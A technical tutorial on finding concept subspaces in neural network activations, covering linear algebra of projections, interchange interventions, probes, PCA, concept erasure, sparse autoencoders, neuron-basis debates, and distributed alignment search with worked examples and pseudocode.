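# Locating Concept Subspaces in Neural Network Activations and Testing Whether They Are Genuine

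## What a concept subspace is

A concept subspace is a set of directions in a neural network's internal activity that carries, or supposedly carries, the value of one concept, such as which country a city is in. Searching for these subspaces is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain the behaviour of trained networks by what happens inside them. A network turns every input into long lists of numbers, which training does not label. A researcher who knew which part of those numbers represented "country" could check what the model had inferred about its input, and change that part to see how the model's behaviour changed. Most of this research uses language models, which predict the next piece of a text.

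Searches for concept subspaces often succeed by their own measures, but it is harder to tell whether a high score means the search found the concept. Explaining why requires some vocabulary and a little linear algebra.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, splits "Vienna" so that the last fragment is "nna". The model looks up a starting vector for each token, the embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time. Both add their output to the vector already there. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write this as

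$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

where $h_i^l$ is the vector at token position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is the attention output and $f_i^l$ the feed-forward output. The vector $h_i^l$ is an activation: the numbers that the network computes at one place for one input. In Llama 3 8B it has 4,096 entries, so each activation is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. There is one such point for every layer and every token, and a claim about a concept subspace has to specify which layer and which position it concerns.

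The residual stream is the running vector at each position, the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every layer uses linear maps (multiplication by a weight matrix) both to read from the stream and to add its output to it. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. An attention head often handles only 64 or 128 dimensions, so different heads can write into separate subspaces without interfering with each other.

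The residual stream also has no privileged basis. If we rotated the whole space and every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave identically. There is therefore no particular reason to expect any single entry of the vector to be meaningful, and a concept's direction may well not line up with any of the 4,096 coordinate axes.

### Directions, subspaces and projection

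A direction in activation space is a vector $r$ of length one. The dot product $r \cdot h$, which multiplies $r$ and an activation $h$ entry by entry and adds up the results, measures how far $h$ extends along $r$. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026), a paper on extracting concept directions from language models, uses this kind of projection to estimate how strongly a concept is present.

A subspace is the set of all vectors one can make by adding up multiples of a few directions. One direction gives a line, and two give a plane. The calculations are simplest with an orthonormal basis, in which each direction has length one and any two are perpendicular (their dot product is zero). If the rows of a matrix $R$ are $k$ such directions, then $Rh$ contains the $k$ coordinates of $h$ inside the subspace. Multiplying by the transpose, $R^\top R h$, puts those coordinates back into the full space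 and gives the projection of $h$, which is its part inside the subspace. The remainder, $h - R^\top R h$, is the part outside. The two parts add up to $h$, so one can change the part inside without changing the part outside.

Many matrices $R$ describe the same subspace, because rotating the basis within the subspace changes $R$ but leaves $R^\top R$ unchanged. The individual rows of $R$ therefore need not mean anything, even when the subspace as a whole does.

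Concept subspaces can have many more dimensions than a line. In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for attributes such as a city's country in Llama 3 8B. An attribute is a concept that researchers treat as a variable, so "country" can take the value Austria or France. The team tried subspaces of 32 to 2,048 dimensions and used 128, about 3 percent of the activation space's dimensions.

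### The linear representation hypothesis

None of this would help if concepts did not sit in linear subspaces. The expectation that they do is the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace its current popularity to a 2022 paper on toy models, which held that "neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space". An older observation about word vectors points the same way: the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" comes out close to "man" minus "woman", as if one fixed direction carried gender. One formal version, which *Do You CARE to Generalize?* adopts for the residual stream, is

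$$h = b + \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

Here $b$ is a constant, each $v_j$ is a unit direction that has an interpretable meaning and is nearly perpendicular to the others, and $\alpha_j$ is the amount of $v_j$ in the current input.

How well the hypothesis holds depends a good deal on which concept is tested and how it is defined. Lee and colleagues describe a small language model trained on moves from the board game Othello. Other researchers trained linear probes on this model, which are small classifiers that read a concept's value from activations. Probes for white against black pieces reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, while probes for "my piece" against "your piece" on the same network reached 99 percent at one of the middle layers. Relations between words also differ in whether they are linear. Country and capital, which often occur together in training text, have a linear relation inside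 the models studied, while company and chief executive do not. Lee and colleagues conclude that nobody can say whether the hypothesis is true without specifying the model, the location, the concept and the data.

Networks also appear to encode some concepts non-linearly, in more than one sense. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. A two-dimensional linear subspace can hold a circle, but no single direction can. Linear methods work less well in other cases. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a language model whose activations encode a bell curve over numbers, with the activations for different means lying along a curved path. Moving in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards a mean of 700 leaves that path, and by the time the predicted mean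 reaches 500, the predicted spread is far too wide. A linear probe can therefore read a concept easily even when the concept does not vary along a straight line. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes the same distinction for image generators.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports that the weekday circle behaves more like seven separate states than a continuous ring. Small changes close to a weekday had little effect later in the network, while changes made between two weekdays had a large effect. Weekday activations from ordinary text clustered around the seven points and left the arcs between them empty. So a linear subspace may represent a concept even though much of the subspace corresponds to no value of that concept.

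### Swapping a subspace between two prompts

Reading a subspace does not show whether it affects the model's output. To test this, researchers change the subspace's value and let the model continue. The standard method is the interchange intervention, or swap, which takes the new value from another prompt. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the base prompt, whose run they alter, is "Vienna is in", and the source prompt, which supplies the new value, is "I love Paris". Without the swap, the model should continue the base prompt with "Austria".

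To perform the swap, we first run the model on the source prompt and save its activation at "Paris" in some layer. We then run the model on the base prompt up to the same layer and take the activation at "nna". We replace the part of that activation that lies in the hypothesised "country" subspace with the corresponding part from "Paris", then run the remaining layers. If the subspace encodes the country, the model should now answer "France".

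A cruder version replaces the whole activation of a component. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, do this in a network that classifies sounds. They ran it on a recording of rain, but replaced the output of its first feed-forward block with the output from a recording of a vacuum cleaner. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753 and the network changed its answer. This shows where relevant information passes through the network, but not what that information is. Replacing the whole activation for "nna" with the one for "Paris" would likewise change country, latitude, language and everything else the model stores there at once.

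Restricting the swap to a subspace gives the formula that most of the research relies on:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + R^\top R\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

The rows of $R$ are an orthonormal basis of the subspace. Three dimensions are enough to follow it by hand. Let $R$ have the single row $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, which has length one because $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$, and let

$$h_{\text{base}} = (2, 1, 5), \qquad h_{\text{source}} = (3, 4, -1).$$

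The base coordinate in the subspace is $0.6 \cdot 2 + 0.8 \cdot 1 = 2$. The source coordinate is $0.6 \cdot 3 + 0.8 \cdot 4 = 5$. The difference is 3, which $R^\top$ turns into $3 \cdot (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.8, 2.4, 0)$. Adding that to the base gives

$$h_{\text{new}} = (3.8, 3.4, 5).$$

The new vector's component along the chosen direction is $0.6 \cdot 3.8 + 0.8 \cdot 3.4 = 5$, the same as the source's. Its component along the perpendicular direction $(-0.8, 0.6, 0)$ is $-1$, the same as the base's, and its third entry is still 5. The first two entries match neither prompt, as expected when the subspace lies at an angle to the coordinate axes. With the row $(3, 4, 0)$, which points the same way but is five times as long, the formula would have added $(45, 60, 0)$, twenty-five times too much.

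Testing the wrong directions can hide a concept. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns $R$ by gradient descent, and illustrated it on a network with two hidden neurons. The network computes the logical AND of two inputs that are each 0 or 1. Its weights first rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so both neurons mix both inputs. The output is the sum of the neurons minus 1.8, and a positive number means "true". With $(0, 1)$ as base and $(1, 1)$ as source, if the network stores its first input separately, replacing that stored value with the source's should change the output from "false" to "true". Swapping the first neuron gives $0.60 + 0.94 - 1.8 = -0.26$, which is still false. Rotating the two neurons back by 20 degrees before swapping the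 first coordinate gives $0.08$, which is true. With that rotation, every possible swap gives the correct output. A researcher who tested only single neurons would have wrongly concluded that the network does not store its two inputs separately.

Changing a country subspace should not affect other attributes, nor should changing their subspaces affect the country. If the researcher swaps the contents of the supposed latitude subspace between the Vienna and Paris prompts, the model should still answer "Austria" to the Vienna prompt. An answer of "France" would mean that the subspace contains country information. An answer of "Austria" is weaker evidence, because swapping a subspace that carried no information would produce it too. This pair could also hardly show that the subspace carries latitude, since the two cities lie within a degree of latitude of each other.

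One pair of prompts settles little in any case, so researchers run many and count. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the model gives the output that the hypothesis predicts:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps with the predicted output}}{\text{all swaps}}$$

If the model names the source city's country in 80 out of 100 country swaps between pairs of cities, the IIA is 80 percent. If $R$ was learned from data, the count should use swaps that were not used to learn it, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) specifies. The choice of pairs also matters, because the expected answer after a swap between Vienna and Salzburg is "Austria" whether or not the subspace does anything.

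### Three claims about one subspace

A researcher who announces "the country subspace" of a model may be claiming any of three things.

1. *Readability.* From the coordinates $Rh$ at "nna", a probe can tell that the city is in Austria.
2. *Control.* Giving those coordinates the value they have at "Paris" makes the model say "France".
3. *Use.* When the model completes "Vienna is in" with nobody intervening, its own computation of the answer runs through this subspace, and the subspace serves as the country there.

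Papers often conflate readability and control, although readability without control is common. *Representation Without Control* (2026) studied whether Google's Gemma distinguishes realised gains and losses from unrealised ones. A direction at layer 18 separated the two, both on the prompts used to find it and on new ones, but pushing activations along it did not reliably change the risks the model chose to take. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested relations between a concept and its parent category in four models. Linear readout worked fairly well in all of them, with accuracies from about 0.5 to 0.9. In Qwen3 14B, however, the same directions often had only a weak effect on the words the model predicted. An activation can contain information that no later part of the network uses. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares notions of representation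 across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, adds that later parts of the system might also interpret the information differently from the researcher.

Researchers disagree more about the step from control to use. Lee and colleagues count a linear representation as causally used if intervening on it produces the corresponding change in the output, which is control as defined above. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, require more evidence because an intervention can establish that a component matters while leaving open several accounts of what it does. In their best example, silencing one brain region in zebra finches stops their song immediately, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had disturbed circuits further along, so its effect did not reliably show what the region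 itself contributes. Language models present a similar complication because later components partly compensate when researchers remove an attention head.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) argues that, for swaps, matching the predicted behaviour is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of the model. A swap puts the network into a state that it might never reach by itself, and the altered activation may then produce "France" by a route that plays no part when the model normally answers "Austria". This stricter standard seems right, because the claim that the model uses the subspace is about how it runs without a swap.

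The available tests therefore address different claims. Probes test readability. IIA tests control, as do scores that also check whether other attributes stay unchanged. Evidence of use has to come from other tests: running the same search where there is nothing to find, checking which directions a successful swap works through, and examining cases where the concept and its usual correlates do not occur together. An IIA of 80 percent on country swaps is evidence of control over the output, but the model could still find the country some other way.

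## Finding candidate directions from activations alone

A search for a country subspace has to start from a guess about where it lies, and guesses based on recorded activations take the least computation. A researcher runs the model once on each prompt and saves the activation at one layer and token position, without changing anything inside the model. For 144 prompts in Llama 3 8B, this gives about 590,000 numbers, which most of the methods below can analyze in a few seconds.

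### Class means, probes and concept activation vectors

The simplest candidate is the difference of class means. The researcher averages the activations of prompts that have the concept, averages those of prompts that lack it, and subtracts:

$$d = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

The dot product $d \cdot h$ then scores any new activation. Finding $d$ takes only two averages and no tuning. Labelled examples can be cheap to produce. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write 144 per concept, for less than a cent per set. A concept with many values needs one mean per value. For fifty countries, the differences between the means span a subspace of at most 49 dimensions, which is the candidate.

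A linear probe, usually a logistic regression, turns an activation into a probability:

$$p(\text{concept} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimise the average of $-\log p$ for the correct label, and the weight vector $w$ is the candidate direction. Training the probe is also quick, but a probe with 4,096 weights can fit almost any labelling of a few hundred prompts, including a random one. Researchers therefore usually penalise large weights and test the probe on held-out prompts.

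In research on image networks, the weight vector of such a classifier goes by the name of concept activation vector. The classifier is usually a support vector machine, which looks for the widest gap between images with the concept and images without it. The vector $v$ comes with its own test, TCAV. For each image, the researcher computes how fast the network's score $f$ for some class, say "melanoma", would change if the activation moved along $v$:

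$$S = \nabla_h f(h) \cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the share of images with the concept for which $S$ is positive, and a score near 0.5 suggests that the concept has little influence on the class. Computing it requires one extra gradient per image. The score is only as reliable as $v$, and classifier weights are often a poor choice of $v$.

### Why a probe's weights can miss the concept's direction

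Suppose an activation has two entries and carries two features. The first, $t$, is $+1$ for true statements and $-1$ for false ones. The second, $f$, is $+1$ for formal and $-1$ for informal language. The network writes them along directions that are not perpendicular:

$$h = t\,(1, 0) + f\,(1, 1)$$

If all four combinations are equally common, the data look like this:

| Statement | $h$ | $h \cdot (1,0)$ | $h \cdot (1,-1)$ |
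|---|---|---|---|
| true, formal | $(2, 1)$ | 2 | 1 |
| true, informal | $(0, -1)$ | 0 | 1 |
| false, formal | $(0, 1)$ | 0 | −1 |
| false, informal | $(-2, -1)$ | −2 | −1 |

The class means are $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, so their difference points exactly along the direction in which truth varies. It makes a poor classifier, because a true informal statement and a false formal one both score 0. Within each class the two entries rise and fall together with formality, so subtracting one from the other cancels formality out. The vector $(1,-1)$ therefore separates the classes perfectly, and logistic regression converges to it, 45 degrees away from the truth direction. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, describe the general case. They also prove that, with unlimited data and the same covariance $\Sigma$ in both classes, logistic regression finds the direction $\Sigma^{-1} d$. (The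 tidy numbers above give a $\Sigma$ without an inverse. With independent noise of variance 0.1 in each entry, $\Sigma^{-1}d$ points along $(1, -0.91)$.)

Both vectors are correct, but they have different roles. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, call the direction along which a network writes a concept its encoding direction, and the direction used to read the concept back out its decoding direction. Changing a concept along its decoding direction can change other concepts too. Since $(1,-1) = 2\,(1,0) - (1,1)$, adding $(1,-1)$ to the activation of a false statement changes its truth value to true but also lowers its formality by 1. The false informal statement moves to $(-1,-2)$, where $f = -2$, a value that no input produces.

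Experiments on real networks show the same thing, though not in every case. Marks and Tegmark used statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" to find directions, then added these directions to LLaMA-2's activations on false statements about Spanish words. They scored the effect from 0 (no change) to 1 (the model labels false statements as true with full confidence). In the 13B model, the direction from logistic regression scored 0.13 and the difference of means scored 0.77, although the two classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the 70B model, the scores were 0.55 and 0.58, and logistic regression did better at making the model label true statements as false.

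Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, stamped dates onto some melanoma images so that skin-cancer models would learn the date as a cue, then retrained the models with a penalty on sensitivity along the date's direction. In VGG16, the date's share of the decision fell from 0.62 to 0.26 when they computed the direction from class means, but only to between 0.54 and 0.60 when they used classifier weights. Two other architectures showed almost no difference. Pahde and colleagues still prefer classifier weights for detecting a concept, because the weights separate the classes better.

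The difference of means has its own weakness, since it cancels other features only when they are equally common in both classes. If three quarters of the true statements in the example were formal and three quarters of the false ones informal, the difference would become $(3,1)$, which is 18 degrees off.

### Principal components and concept erasure

Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. Its first component is the unit vector $u$ along which the activations vary most,

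$$\max_{\|u\|=1} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(u \cdot (h_i - \bar h)\big)^2$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation, and each later component does the same among the directions perpendicular to the earlier ones. One matrix decomposition gives them all. They match a concept only if the concept dominates the variation. In the example above, the first component is about $(1, 0.62)$, a blend of truth and formality. Marks and Tegmark saw true and false statements separate clearly in the first two components when they kept topic and sentence structure fixed. When they read activations at a statement's last word instead of its full stop, the components sometimes grouped statements by that word, so that all those ending in "China" fell together whether true or not.

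Partial least squares is the counterpart of PCA for labelled data. It finds directions along which the activations vary together with the label. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used it to test how many dimensions separate correct from incorrect answers in 11 language models. Separation was measured by AUC, the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random incorrect one (guessing gives 0.5). In every model, AUC was highest with 2 to 8 dimensions. In GPT-2, it fell from 0.76 with 3 dimensions to 0.62 with 32, because the extra directions added mostly noise.

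Erasure methods work backwards: they remove directions until no linear probe can read the concept, and the removed directions are the candidate subspace. Iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues published in 2020, trains a probe, scales its weights to a unit vector $w$, deletes that direction from every activation,

$$h \leftarrow h - w\,(w \cdot h)$$

and repeats with a new probe until accuracy falls to chance. The cost is one probe per round. The method also tends to remove too much. In the two-dimensional example, deleting $(1,-1)$ leaves class means at $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(-0.5,-0.5)$, so a second round has something left to read and deletes the rest of the plane, formality included.

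LEACE, a method that Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, reaches the goal in one step with the smallest average change to the activations. For a yes-or-no concept its formula reduces to

$$h' = h - d\,\frac{d^\top \Sigma_h^{-1}(h - \bar h)}{d^\top \Sigma_h^{-1} d}$$

where $\Sigma_h$ is the covariance of all the activations together. The fraction reads the concept along its decoding direction, and $d$ removes that amount along the encoding direction. In the example, $(x_1, x_2)$ becomes $(x_2, x_2)$. True and false statements now coincide, and formality survives untouched. The main cost is inverting one covariance matrix, which has 4,096 rows in Llama 3 8B. Both methods guarantee only that linear probes fail. A non-linear probe may still succeed, and whether the model needed the information is a question for the tests of removal near the end of the search.

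### Control tasks and unused information

High accuracy can come from the probe itself. A probe that sees "walk" often enough can memorise that it is a verb, even if the activation encodes only which word it is. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this, which *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) lays out in two steps. The researcher assigns every word in the vocabulary a random label, then labels the whole corpus accordingly, so that "walk" gets the same random tag wherever it occurs. The same kind of probe, trained on these labels, can only succeed by memorising words. Selectivity is the difference between the two results:

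$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

A probe with 97 percent accuracy on the real task and 92 percent on the control task has a selectivity of only 5 points. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a low value is a sign that nobody can tell what the probe exploited, which is a weaker claim than saying the activations lack the concept. Hewitt and Liang found that, when predicting parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy, which is one reason linear probes remain the default.

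Critics have found problems with selectivity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a control task always gives "love" the same tag, though the word can be a noun or a verb, and that the ideal solver is a lookup table. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell substantially when the probes used activations from a model with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, so one cannot compare selectivity across models as if it measured only the probe.

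A simpler safeguard for a country probe is to test it on cities absent from its training data. If countries are assigned to cities at random, memorising the training pairs cannot help the probe predict the countries assigned to unseen cities. Cho and colleagues similarly never let the same question appear in both training and test data.

Even a selective probe that works on new cities shows only that a feature can be read from the activation, which may hold leftover information that no later layer uses. A feature can also be readable because it usually accompanies another one that the model does use. The probe is trained only on activations and labels, so its training can't distinguish these cases from a feature the model uses. In Marks and Tegmark's results, a direction's accuracy was a poor predictor of its influence on the model. Besides the two equally accurate directions with very different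 effects, they tested a direction that separates likely from unlikely text. It classified truth worse than chance on some datasets, yet its class-mean version scored 0.70 at making the 13B model accept false Spanish statements, perhaps because the true statements in that dataset are also the likely ones.

### Sparse autoencoders and unsupervised splitting

All the methods so far except PCA require the researcher to name the concept first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead tries to list every direction that the network uses. It is a small network that rewrites an activation as a longer vector $z$, most of whose entries are zero, and rebuilds the activation from it:

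$$z = \text{act}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises $\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_0$, where $\|z\|_0$ counts the non-zero entries of $z$ and $\text{act}$ sets weak entries to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a candidate direction, or "feature". SAEs need no labels for training, but they take far more activations and computing than a probe, and each feature must then be interpreted, usually by a language model that is given examples on which the feature is active. One concept may also be split across several features. Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, in *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, give the example of "Einstein" split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

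AxBench compared SAEs with methods that need less compute on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, using 500 concepts at each of four layers. It tested how well each method detected a concept in text, some of which used a related word in another sense, and how well it steered the model towards mentioning the concept. Difference of means was among the best at detection. Plain prompting was best at steering, followed by finetuning. SAEs were not competitive at either task, even though the concepts came from descriptions of SAE features, which should have helped them. Cho and colleagues also found that no single SAE feature explained more than 6 percent of the variance in whether an answer was correct.

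Poor descriptions may be part of the explanation. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched SAE features to users' topic tags on Stack Exchange posts. They considered only tags with at least 50 posts, kept the 50 best matches, and chose a steering strength for each. These features steered Gemma 2 9B almost as well as LoRA, a form of finetuning that takes little compute, but less well than prompting. So SAEs contain useful directions, but finding them took labels, and a researcher with labels can compute class means directly.

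SAE features are single directions, while an attribute such as country may need a subspace with several dimensions. Huang and Hahn (2026), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, look for such subspaces without labels. They assume that an attribute takes one value at a time (a city is in only one country) and that separate attributes vary independently. If so, activations inside the right subspace cluster on a few lines, one per value, and each activation has a close neighbour. In a subspace that mixes two attributes, the activations spread out. The method therefore learns a rotation of the activation space, splits the rotated coordinates into blocks, and minimises each activation's distance to its nearest neighbour within every block. It merges two blocks if they still share a lot of information.

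Huang and Hahn tested the result on GPT-2, in five places where earlier research had established which information the model uses. They swapped one block at a time between prompts and measured how far the effect concentrated in a few blocks, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their method averaged 0.71, against 0.56 for clusters of SAE features, 0.38 and 0.32 for two versions of PCA, and 0.21 for random directions. These are good results for a search without labels, but individual scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.90. The method also cannot separate directions that overlap, such as truth and formality in the two-dimensional example, because no rotation would put them into different coordinates.

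Goyal and colleagues use labels for the model's behaviour but not for the concepts. They group prompts by what the model does, such as how often it refuses, and look for directions such that changing the activations along just one is enough to move a prompt from one group to another. On synthetic data with linear mixing, the recovered factors correlated with the true ones at 0.99, compared with 0.76 for an ordinary autoencoder. The method has to assume that changing one real concept is also enough to move a prompt between groups.

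### Whether single neurons would do

Researchers developed many of these methods because they had concluded years ago that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts. The neurons in question are the hidden units of feed-forward blocks. Unlike the residual stream, these units have a natural basis, because the block applies its non-linear function to each unit separately. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a description of a model's computation in terms of these neurons is as sparse as one in terms of SAE features. In late 2026, several teams challenged the earlier conclusion that neurons mix unrelated concepts.

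The boldest version comes from Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job, but warns that the figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still count. The companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, reports firmer measurements from a related model. Silencing the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in that model's expert layers raised prediction loss by only 2.9 percent, and short written descriptions of neurons were enough to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do mix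 unrelated things.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and adds "John" in both cases. In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

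Each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, so a model's neurons provide a finite list of candidate directions that need no labels or extra training. In *Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons chosen from this list steered models about as well as trained methods, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labels.

Subspaces are still useful even with the list. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, so a concept like "country" probably corresponds to the span of many neurons' output vectors. Finding those neurons is harder in larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep loss from rising more than 2.9 percent. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed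 fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. This is consistent with the claim that most neurons have one function, but it means that picking the right few hundred neurons is also a search problem, and that a learned subspace of 128 dimensions may well be the more compact description.

### Choosing a method

Without labels, the sensible starting points are neurons or an existing SAE for the model. Splitting the space into subspaces makes sense when the researcher does not yet know which attributes to look for. Once there are a few dozen labels, class means are hard to beat. Cho and colleagues classified answers by their distance to the two class means within a subspace found by partial least squares. On GPT-2, this method reached an AUC of 0.60 with 5 labelled examples, 0.69 with 25 and 0.76 with 100. On Qwen2 7B, it matched logistic regression up to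 100 labels and slightly outperformed it with 400 (0.907 against 0.894).

Even with more labels, the choice between a probe and the class means depends on the goal. For detecting the concept, a probe is worth training and comparing with the means. For changing it, the means remain the better first candidate, provided that other features are balanced across the classes. Erasure becomes useful once there are enough labels to estimate a covariance matrix, which for 4,096 dimensions means thousands of activations unless one reduces the number of dimensions first. Variety in the training data matters at least as much as quantity. Directions that Cho and colleagues learned from one set of questions scored only 0.39 to 0.66 on others, while training on several sets together gave scores of 0.73 to 0.91 in instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters.

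Class means, probes, PCA, erasure and SAEs yield only candidate directions, because they all choose directions by how the activations are arranged, without accounting for what the later layers do. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) note in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes and SAEs can yield plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The next step is therefore to test the candidate by swapping its value between prompts.

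## Learning a subspace by swapping it between prompts

A swap can test a country subspace that another method proposed, but it can also provide the training signal for finding one. In distributed alignment search (DAS), the researcher starts with a random subspace, swaps it between prompts, measures how far the model's output is from the output the hypothesis predicts, and adjusts the subspace to reduce the difference.

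### Writing the hypothesis as a program

The researcher first writes the hypothesis as a causal model, a small program whose variables stand for the steps the network supposedly takes. For the country prompts, the program needs only one intermediate variable, the city's country, which it looks up and then outputs. Overwriting that variable predicts what the network should output after a swap. If the city is Vienna and we overwrite the country with the value for Paris, the program outputs "France". A training example consists of a base prompt, a source prompt and this predicted output, which serves as the label. The program can label any pair, so training data are easy to generate, and 200 cities give 39,800 ordered pairs.

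Prompt pairs are most informative when the output predicted after the swap differs from the answers to both prompts. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives the example of 17 + 25 and 30 + 47. If the model carries the one, replacing the first sum's carry (1) with the second's (0) should change the answer from 42 to 32. Copying the second sum's answer, 77, would count as a failure.

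Wu, Geiger and colleagues built similar pairs of prompts in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) for Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model. The task was to answer "yes" if a price lay between two bounds. A price of $1.50 is too low for the bounds $2.50 and $7.50, and $9.50 is too high for $3.50 and $8.50, so the correct answer to both prompts is "no". If the model stores whether the price is above the lower bound, moving that value from the second prompt to the first should change the answer to "yes", because $1.50 is below the first prompt's upper bound.

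The Vienna and Paris pair is weaker in this respect. Swapping a subspace that carried the city's whole identity would also turn "Austria" into "France", and choosing other cities does not help as long as every prompt asks for the country. Ruling out such a subspace requires prompts about other attributes, whose answers should stay the same after the swap. These prompts can also be included in training.

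Pairs also need to include prompts for which rival hypotheses predict different outputs. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, tested three explanations of how a model picks a pronoun for, say, a technician. These were that the model recalls the pronoun the text used for the technician, repeats the most recent pronoun, or follows the stereotype for the occupation. In Gemma-2 9B, the first explanation reached an IIA of 1.00 on a mixed set of pairs, in which different explanations can predict the same pronoun. It reached only 0.52 on pairs whose source prompts made it predict a different pronoun from the other two.

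Most researchers then discard the pairs that include a prompt the model gets wrong. If a model places Vienna in Germany, even a perfect country subspace will carry over "Germany" when Vienna is the source, and the swap will be marked wrong because the label is "Austria". Discarding these pairs means that the result covers only cases the model handles correctly. Wu and colleagues kept all the pairs, although Alpaca answered only 85 percent of the price questions correctly. Their best IIA for a hypothesis with two variables, one per bound, was 0.86. It was 0.88 on correctly answered inputs and 0.71 on 1,000 inputs that the model got wrong, which suggests that the model processes many of the latter in the same way and makes its error late in the computation.

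### Training the matrix

During training, the network's weights stay frozen and only the matrix $R$ in the swap formula changes. The loss is the cross-entropy between the program's output and the network's. When the program outputs a single answer $y$, this is

$$L(R) = -\sum_{(\text{base},\,\text{source},\,y)} \log p\,(y \mid \text{base},\; h_{\text{base}} \leftarrow h_{\text{new}})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to $y$ after the swap. IIA itself cannot serve as the loss, because it only counts right and wrong outputs and so has no useful gradient. The whole procedure looks like this:

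```
write the causal model; generate (base, source, label) triples
drop triples with a prompt that the model answers wrongly
split the rest into training, validation and test sets
freeze the model

for each layer, token position, subspace size k and random seed:
    R = random k × d matrix with orthonormal rows
    for each batch of training triples:
        h_source = activation at the site when the model runs on source
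        h_base   = activation at the site when the model runs on base
        h_new    = h_base + Rᵀ R (h_source − h_base)
        p        = model's output on base with h_new in place of h_base
        loss     = average of −log p[label]
        update R by gradient descent, keeping its rows orthonormal
    record IIA on the validation set

pick the best configuration; report its IIA on the test set
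```

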